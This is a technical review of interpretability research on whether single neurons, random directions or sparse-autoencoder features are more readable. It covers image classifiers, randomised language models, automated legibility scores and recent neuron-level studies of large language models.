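The comparison with random directions is older than most legibility scores. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the common practice of studying a network one unit at a time. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations on image x. To study unit i, researchers looked for the images that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is the direction with weight 1 on unit i and 0 on every other unit, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the weighted sum defined earlier. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the images that maximise ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where v is a random direction.

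They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. In both, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, one random direction appeared to respond to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations and not in its individual units.

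They judged the images by eye, which is the practice that Leavitt and Morcos later criticised. There is also a simple reason why almost any direction should produce a coherent set of images. If v has length 1, then for any two images

|⟨φ(x₁), v⟩ − ⟨φ(x₂), v⟩| ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖.

Images with similar activations in the layer therefore have similar values along every direction. If one handwritten 2 ranks first, similar-looking 2s will rank just below it. The coherent images show that the network represents similar images in similar ways, which would be true for any direction the researchers picked.

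Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a score. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled the pixels that belong to various objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.
2. For each unit, set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in these images, and mark the regions above it.
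3. For each of 1,197 concepts, calculate the intersection over union of the marked regions and the labelled ones.
4. Match the unit to its best concept if this value exceeds 0.04, and count how many different concepts the layer's units match.

They applied this to a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, then rotated the layer's axes at random. If f(x) is the original list of activations and Q is the rotation, the new list is r = Qf(x). Each new axis mixes all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/√256 = 1/16 on each. The rotation loses no information because it can be undone. If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)), so the predictions stay the same.

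After the rotation, the number of different concepts fell by 80%. With partial rotations it fell gradually. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, rotating the axes would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many. Bau and colleagues concluded that training had aligned concepts with individual units, and that a layer's readability is separate from how useful its information is for classification. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. In a comparison on five concepts, the best single unit matched most of them better than the best rotated axis did.

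The results conflict less than the conclusions because the two groups tested different things. Szegedy and colleagues checked only whether the top few images for a direction have something in common. Bau and colleagues checked whether the regions that activate it match a labelled concept across a whole dataset. A random direction's top images could all be street scenes, even if it responds to cars in one and the road in another. The direction would look meaningful from those images but match neither concept.

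The 80% drop is in the number of different concepts matched, so it doesn't mean that four in five random directions are unreadable. The score falls when many rotated axes match the same common concept, such as sky, and it leaves out any axis with a clear meaning that is missing from the list of concepts. These scoring rules may exaggerate the drop, but they applied equally before the rotation and are unlikely to explain all of it. The labels in this layer were also fairly good. Among units that people could label consistently, raters accepted 71% of the automated labels and 91% of those written by people. The experiment is good evidence, at least for this layer, against the claim that single units are no more readable than random directions.

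### Random directions in language models

Whether a layer's axes are special depends partly on the layer's role in the network. In many layers, each unit's value passes separately through a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Rotating the values before this step would change the result, so there is reason to expect training to use the individual axes. The *residual stream* of a language model, however, is a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. Later layers read it through weight matrices, and changing those matrices could largely compensate for a rotation of the stream, so there is little reason to expect its axes to have clear meanings.

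In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small model from Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared an SAE's learned features with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose activations are as independent of each other as possible. They scored 150 directions from each method using simulation scoring, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicting the activations.

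The SAE's learned features scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. ICA matched them by layer 4, and they had almost no advantage in the final layer. The axes of the residual stream did no better than random directions, even though other researchers had found that language models tend to store some information along them.

Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways in which the comparison might have favoured the SAE. The first was top-and-random scoring. When they repeated the test with random texts only, all the scores fell, but the SAE's features still scored higher, especially in the early layers. The second was that SAE features, unlike ordinary directions, have a threshold below which their activation is zero. They report that this threshold did not explain the SAE's advantage.

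Some learned features were not readable, even though the average score was high. The first five in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the one that scored −0.11 was described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

Random directions may score low partly because each one adds up many unrelated contributions. Such sums tend to follow a bell curve, with few values that stand out. A feature that is usually inactive and occasionally very active gives the explainer a clearer pattern to describe. Among the learned features, scores correlated weakly (roughly 0.15 to 0.24) with how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the activations were. ICA, which searches for directions whose activations do not follow a bell curve, scored best among the alternatives.

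SAE features also score higher than other directions in larger models. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, found that features from SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models received significantly higher automated ratings than neurons, PCA directions and the axes of the residual stream.

### Searching for a readable direction

A random direction is an easy baseline to beat because nobody has searched for a good one. In their 2023 project on GPT-2, Bills and colleagues searched for better directions. They started with random directions in a late layer of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction by gradient ascent so that its activations better matched the description, and repeated both steps. After ten rounds, the average score rose from 0.061 to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in the same layer.

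The result shows that a layer can contain many directions far more readable than its neurons, but not that the network uses them. A direction in a layer of n neurons has n adjustable weights, so one can usually choose weights that produce any desired activations on up to n tokens. This layer has 3,072 neurons, while ten excerpts of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens. A search could therefore find a direction that matches almost any description perfectly on those excerpts but fails on every other text.

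Testing on new texts solves that problem, but a search that rewards readability can still find information that the network encodes and doesn't use.

An SAE also searches for directions, although it optimises reconstruction and sparsity instead of readability. Random directions don't control for that search, so a fairer baseline is an SAE trained in the same way on an untrained network.

### Language models that have learned nothing

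Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Besides each trained model, they used three randomised versions and a noise control:

- **All weights random.** They replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. This included the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.
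- **Random weights, trained embeddings.** They did the same but kept the trained model's token embeddings.
- **Initial weights.** They used the model as it was before its first training step.
- **Noise control.** They kept the trained model but gave it fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token occurred.

The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Each had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and 32 of them could be active at once. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 sampled features from each SAE, and the descriptions were tested mainly with fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

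In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and all three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Detection scores followed a similar pattern.

The results hardly changed when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or varied the number of features. They also tried extremely small SAEs, with only four features active at once, on the 1-billion-parameter model. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their features scored about as high as before. A good rating for a sample of features is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured most of what is in a layer.

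The noise control shows that the judge does not give every feature a high score. It kept the trained weights, the text and the rating procedure but removed the link between a token and its embedding, the numbers that represent it. The randomised versions keep this link, because a token has the same embedding every time it occurs. The link alone seems to be enough to produce many readable features.

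### Telling simple features from abstract ones

Many features of the randomised models responded to a single token. Heap and colleagues measured this with *token entropy*. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

here measured in bits. If all the activation falls on one token, H is 0. If it is spread evenly over eight different tokens, H is 3.

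In the trained models, entropy rose from earlier to later layers, as expected if later features respond to more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference because "fires on one particular word" and "fires on discussions of economic development" can both be accurate descriptions.

In three examples from the untrained and randomised models, each feature fired on the same spelling across different meanings. One feature of the model with its initial weights fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A feature of a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Another, from the version with trained embeddings, fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the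 surname Dovlatov. In the trained model, by contrast, one feature fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of organisations concerned with economic development.

A feature can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control had the highest entropy because its features fired on scattered tokens with no common meaning. In the randomised models, features that fired on more kinds of token generally had lower fuzzing scores. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way the judge could predict. Heap and colleagues conclude that average ratings can hide what the network learned, and they explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

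They propose two explanations for the readable features of random networks. One is that the text itself already has a structure that an SAE can separate, and a random network preserves it. Suppose that each token's embedding x is a mixture of a few active concepts z, so that x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

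Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few concepts are active. An SAE trained on the result could still separate these concepts.

The other explanation is that random networks create or strengthen this kind of structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and measured how sparsely an SAE could represent the results. Outputs from unstructured Gaussian noise were almost as easy to represent sparsely as outputs from structured data. Real word embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. The researchers found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in a full language model.

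Random networks may look more readable on language than on other kinds of data. Many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, so a feature that fires rarely can look meaningful without any learning. Heap and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, has no single symbol that an untrained network could pass along.

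### Tests on which trained models do better

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, trained on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model before and after the model itself was trained. The SAEs from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated ratings. Karvonen and colleagues used detection, whereas Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, and this might explain some of the difference between the studies.

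The trained model had a much larger lead on most tests that used human labels. In sparse probing, the researchers look for a feature that separates texts with a given label, such as a profession or a programming language, and measure how accurately it predicts that label in new texts. In another test, they take a classifier that relies on gender to predict a person's profession, switch off the gender-related features, and see whether its predictions improve. Features from the trained model did significantly better on both tests.

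The untrained model did better on one test, which measures whether switching off the features for one label lowers accuracy on that label but not on others. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because classifiers based on the untrained model were less accurate to begin with, which makes changes in their accuracy hard to compare.

Tests that use labels still need baselines. Predicting labels from all the activations, without an SAE, was 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% accurate for the untrained one. An untrained network retains enough information about the words in a text to identify its topic or language quite well. The more telling result is that the untrained model's SAE features did about as well as, or worse than, the layer's original activations.

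According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated ratings clearly separated trained from random versions of a one-layer language model. This is consistent with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. A gap in a small model therefore does not guarantee one in a large model.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An untrained network tests whether the features depend on what the network has learned. Researchers can also keep the trained network and limit what the SAE learns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the directions that rebuild the layer's activations. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

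- a *frozen decoder*, whose directions stay random throughout training;
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions start at random and can move only a limited distance;
- a *frozen encoder*, which computes activations from random weights and learns only each feature's threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE and then tried to tell 50 texts that activate a feature from 50 that do not. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 on average, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 according to the results section or 0.87 according to the abstract. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high rating is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

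But the soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. Each direction d must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point d₀, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It can therefore become

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to d₀. The cosine similarity between d and u is 0.6. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the dictionary has almost no chance of containing a direction that exactly matches a given concept. Even so, the limit lets a feature move much closer to a concept than a random direction would be.

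The encoder of the soft-frozen SAE is also free to learn, and it determines which texts activate each feature, which is what automated ratings measure. Freezing the decoder therefore restricts what a feature adds to the reconstruction more than it restricts when the feature activates.

The frozen encoder is the stricter control for a legibility score, because each feature responds to a random direction and training sets only the threshold above which a response counts. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so some random directions are evidently readable once the threshold removes their weaker activations. Most scored far below the ordinary SAE's average of 0.90. The ratings can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from one with random activation patterns, although they barely distinguish it from the soft-frozen version. That last gap is 0.02 or 0.03, and it could be larger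 or smaller in another run, since the ratings come from a single run of each SAE.

For their other measures, Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training three times. Ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons on reconstructing activations, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on a test of editing facts. The restricted versions came surprisingly close, but the claim that they "match" ordinary SAEs is too strong for these results.

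An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful features. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Three of four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active. The fourth type found 43% of the true directions.

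Another check on a learned feature is to train the SAE again and see whether the feature reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but some recurred almost every time and others almost never.

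Stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, had higher detection scores than unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. In the raw counts that Gerasimov and colleagues report, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones had a perfect score, but this ratio is not adjusted for the size of each group. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. As with token entropy, the descriptions contained information that the scores did not.

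Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same region of the layer's space, even though the individual directions differed. The SAEs may have been dividing the same information in different ways, so an unstable feature is not necessarily noise.

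## Are neurons or learned features easier to read?

In direct comparisons, people and language models have found learned features easier to describe than neurons. The difference was very large in a small language model and 4 to 9 percentage points in two image networks. But in 2026, several groups reported that neurons in much larger language models are readable enough to study directly. These findings can both be correct, because the 2026 groups use better tools, focus on each neuron's strongest activations, and often treat a family of related inputs as one concept.

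### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Finding learned features requires training a second model, which never reconstructs a layer exactly. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because single neurons seemed unreadable. Besides polysemantic neurons and poor automated descriptions, Shone and Dunlap list two observations behind the move to learned features: concepts seem to change form from one layer to the next, and recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons.

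In an influential study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on the neurons of a one-layer language model. One of the learned features fires on Arabic script. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The neuron whose activations were most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small fraction of what activated it. The feature's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 in magnitude to 27 neurons, so someone who studied neurons one at a time would have missed it.

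Neel Nanda, a researcher outside the project, repeated the work on another one-layer model. Only 4% of the learned features there could be accounted for by a single neuron, and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The other 92% drew on many neurons.

### One rater and 162 features and neurons

To find out whether such features were typical, Bricken and colleagues had one of their number, Adam Jermyn, rate 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each one and scored it as follows:

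| What he scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well it fits the tokens that activate the item | 0–5 |
| How well it fits the tokens that the item makes more likely in the output | 0–3 |
| If some of those output tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly weaker | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the extra point is available only when some output tokens don't fit. Three of the 14 points depend on how the feature or neuron affects the output, which most legibility scores ignore.

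The researchers thought earlier work had relied too heavily on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which can make a polysemantic neuron look as if it had one meaning. They divided the activation range of each neuron or feature into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from all 11. Jermyn scored 412 intervals, or about 2.5 per neuron or feature. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median for feature intervals was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

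That gap is too large to attribute to one person's taste, but the exact numbers are less reliable. Jermyn was a co-author, and someone who knows both neurons and learned features well might recognise a learned feature from its pattern of activations. The researchers had also excluded 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features, about 11%, because they never or almost never fired. They reported that hardly any of the features that fired very rarely were interpretable.

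Bricken and colleagues also had the language model Claude describe features and neurons, then use the descriptions to predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used a description to judge whether a feature or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the scores corrected for chance are 0.48 and 0.16. Learned features have also scored higher than neurons in later automated ratings of larger models, including those in SAEBench.

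The neurons make up the whole layer, but the features only approximate it. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. With an SAE of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. So even if the features have a high median score, they leave out part of what the layer does.

### Comparisons in image networks

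Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, made a similar comparison in an image network, using a program in place of new human raters. For each direction u they took the five images x₁, …, x₅ that activate it most and calculated an interpretability index:

II(u) = average of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over pairs of these images,

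where sim measures how alike two images look. A direction scores high if its strongest exemplars resemble each other.

The researchers checked the similarity measure against human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. A program using the measure took the same forced-choice test, and the researchers scored its agreement with people on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored at most 0.71, in the early layers of ResNet-50, and did worse in later layers. The researchers did not test the index itself directly against human answers.

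Klindt and colleagues therefore restricted their main comparison to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images. They compared its 256 neurons with directions from K-means, a method that sorts images into groups with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. The K-means directions scored higher than both the neurons and an SAE's features (−0.0159 against −0.0188 for the SAE). The scale is arbitrary, so only the order of the scores is meaningful.

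The index probably favours K-means, which groups images that the layer represents in similar ways. In an early layer, activations depend largely on colour and texture, so these images tend to look alike and a high index is almost guaranteed. Klindt and colleagues found a gap between neurons and K-means directions even in untrained networks, so learning can't explain the whole gap.

The best human evidence comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and analysed the results of the 392 who completed them successfully. They tested 80 neurons in each network (one channel each, as in the earlier human experiments) and paired every neuron with a learned feature from the same layer:

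1. Take the 300 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Record the whole layer's activations A on these images and split them into ten directions, so that A ≈ ZDᵀ. The columns of D are the directions, and Z holds the activation of each direction on each image. No entry of D or Z may be negative.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.

This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, rebuilds activations from a small set of parts, as an SAE does. If a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, the chosen direction should isolate the most common one.

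Participants did the same forced-choice task as in Borowski's experiments, with photographs as references. Each person saw only neurons or only learned features. The first experiment used the original design, in which people can sometimes succeed by elimination. The other two experiments made this harder by using weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

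| Network | Weak references | Learned features, correct | Neurons, correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | original design | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | matched categories | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | matched categories | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. When the categories matched, people knew the answer in about 70% of trials with ResNet-50's features and 52% with its neurons, after correction for guessing. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and thought the matching had only partly removed the shortcut.

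The procedure favoured learned features, because each one came from images that already activated the neuron and was the most prominent of ten. The result shows that there is usually a more readable direction close to a neuron. It is weaker evidence about a typical feature from a dictionary trained on the whole dataset. Colin and colleagues leave such dictionaries to future work, and they did not include an untrained network for comparison.

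A feature or neuron could be easy to read but irrelevant to the network's decisions. The researchers therefore estimated how much the score for the image's class would change if they altered each one slightly, using gradients rather than ablation. In ResNet-50, the estimates for neurons and features did not differ significantly (p = 0.36), and in VGG16 the estimates were slightly higher for features.

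Features from deeper layers were easier to read in both networks, while neurons showed no significant trend with depth. The choice between neurons and features also changed the comparison between networks. People read the two networks' neurons about equally well, but they read ResNet-50's features better than VGG16's (85.1% against 81.5%, p = 0.016). Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 spreads its concepts over more neurons. They measured this for each direction d in a layer of p neurons with

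H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂)/(√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. H is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for equal weights on all of them. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. This difference was significant but small, and with only two networks it can't establish the cause. It does support the concern that scores for single neurons can hide differences between networks.

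Learned features also did better on a benchmark drawn from another large user study. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that SAE features had much more consistent meanings than the original neurons in models such as CLIP, which connects images with text. Wider and sparser SAEs gave the largest gains.

### Explaining a behaviour with neurons

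Researchers often look for the *circuit* behind a behaviour, a small part of the network that is enough to produce it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from learned features had seemed to need far fewer units than circuits built from neurons largely because of how earlier researchers had compared them.

They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers fix every candidate unit outside it at its average activation and calculate

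faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the whole model and ∅ means that all the candidate units are fixed. If m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.2 with everything fixed and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/3.8, or about 0.95. They also do the reverse and fix only the units inside the circuit, which should destroy the preference for the correct verb.

Earlier researchers had compared SAE features with the numbers that a layer of neurons sends to the residual stream, whose individual axes are unlikely to have clear meanings. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating which units matter closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, in a model with 458,752. (The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts twice.)

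A small circuit has fewer neurons to read, but each one could still be hard to describe. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence on this from a question that requires finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

### Reading the neurons of a larger model

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire made the fullest case for neurons in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* language model. Its neurons are divided into many groups, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts.

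They first asked how many of a neuron's activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description that covers only these extremes leaves out about 94% of the neuron's activations but may include most of what the network uses. This is a better reason than convenience for focusing on strong activations, although the average loss could rise only slightly even if the model did much worse on a few kinds of text.

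Next, Tigges and colleagues counted what they call a neuron's *modes*. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Two texts on different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

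Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways. In the first test, a judge that saw only the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so even a much too broad description could have scored well. In the second test, a model used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but other things might activate them too.

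The third test is the most informative. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. The score is

(L_off − L_sim)/(L_off − L_best),

where L_off is the loss with the neuron off, L_sim is the loss with simulated activations, and L_best is the lowest loss that such a repair could achieve. The result was 73%. If switching a neuron off added 100 units of loss and a perfect repair could remove 80 of them, the simulated activations would remove about 58. A correlation treats an error of a given size the same wherever it occurs, but this score penalises errors most where the rest of the network depends on the neuron.

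Tigges and colleagues used a much larger model and better tools than Bricken and colleagues. They also judged neurons mainly by their strong activations, whereas Bricken's team gave weak and strong activations equal weight. Any of these differences could help explain why neurons looked unreadable in 2023 and readable in 2026. To find out whether neurons are now as readable as learned features, researchers would have to rate both in the same modern model, using the same texts and range of activations.

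### How many neurons, and on which texts?

The 92.2% figure excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left those neurons untouched. inneratom-ai found that once they are included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together requires only 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss. Their tests of 23 open models showed that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, up to about 286,000 per token.

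That number is larger than the 200 neurons that suffice for subject-verb agreement, but the tasks are very different. The 200 neurons only have to favour one verb form over another, while the remaining neurons stay at their average values. The larger set has to preserve the model's predictions for every kind of text, with the remaining neurons set to zero.

inneratom-ai also question how much of the tidiness belongs to the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective, firing strongly on only a few different tokens, when the researchers measured them on the tokens that the router had sent. When they sorted the same tokens with K-means instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the text. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends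 much less on the token.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most, because one purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested. The essay proposes testing neurons on gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether a description predicts the model's behaviour any better than reading the prompt does.

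testingthewaters reports no experiments, but the concern is reasonable, since earlier researchers found a neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset. It applies equally to learned features, whose descriptions also come from a particular collection of text. It is therefore a reason to distrust high scores in general, and doesn't favour features over neurons.

### What counts as one concept?

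Cammarata, who also worked on the Goodfire study, gives the most quoted figure for neurons in language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. They do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In the 2023 OpenAI project that he started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure.

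A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two signs push the output in opposite directions. Describing them separately makes sense, but it also raises the count, because a neuron that was strongly positive on cats and strongly negative on tax law would count as two poles with one job each.

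The estimate also depends on how much of the activation range one examines. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic. Its weaker activations include stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who looks only at the strong activations will count one topic, but including the weak ones could give three topics, or a single broader one such as "travel in the age of steam".

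Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron share no single property. Another neuron at first detected the letters "iy", and during training it came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single function that has expanded to related inputs. A stricter rater could agree with Cammarata about when the neuron fires but still call it polysemantic, since no short definition covers both the letters and the phrase.

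The same disagreement affects the older evidence. Bricken and colleagues saw the neuron that responds to several non-English languages as a mixture, and suggested that the network could safely combine the languages because two of them rarely occur together. But "text that is not in English" is also a concept, and Cammarata found in image networks that smaller models have neurons for broader categories. Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the problem by testing whether a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that stood for Russian in one text and Korean in another would pass that test because it contributes only one of them at a time.

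Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on these choices, but he doesn't think it matters much. He included a number because early readers of his essay felt lost without one. He cares more about why certain things share a neuron than about how many there are. Counting modes by their role in the computation makes the answer depend less on a rater's sense of what belongs together, but researchers still have to decide how similar the causes and uses of two activations must be for them to count as one mode.

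A broad concept can still be the wrong description of a neuron, and testing its predictions can reveal the error. For example, a neuron that responds to non-English text in general should fire on most other languages, not just a few, and one that responds to travel in the age of steam should fire on a text about a steam railway. Random passages rarely include such cases, so a fair test would need passages chosen to include them. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% estimate with its own labelling study.

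## Are the readable units in image networks the ones the network needs?

In image classifiers, the units that look easiest to interpret are not especially important for overall accuracy, but switching one off can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. In image generators, switching off units labelled with an object can remove that object from the image, and switching them on can add it. Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2020, before researchers had legibility scores for large numbers of units. They instead measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of image, or how well it matches a labelled concept.

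### Class selectivity

*Class selectivity* compares a unit's response to its preferred class with its response to all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on images of the preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other images. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If a unit's activation averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

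Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, treated selective units as the interpretable ones. A "cat neuron" that is active only for cats is easy to understand, while a neuron that responds to a burger, a giraffe and a house is confusing.

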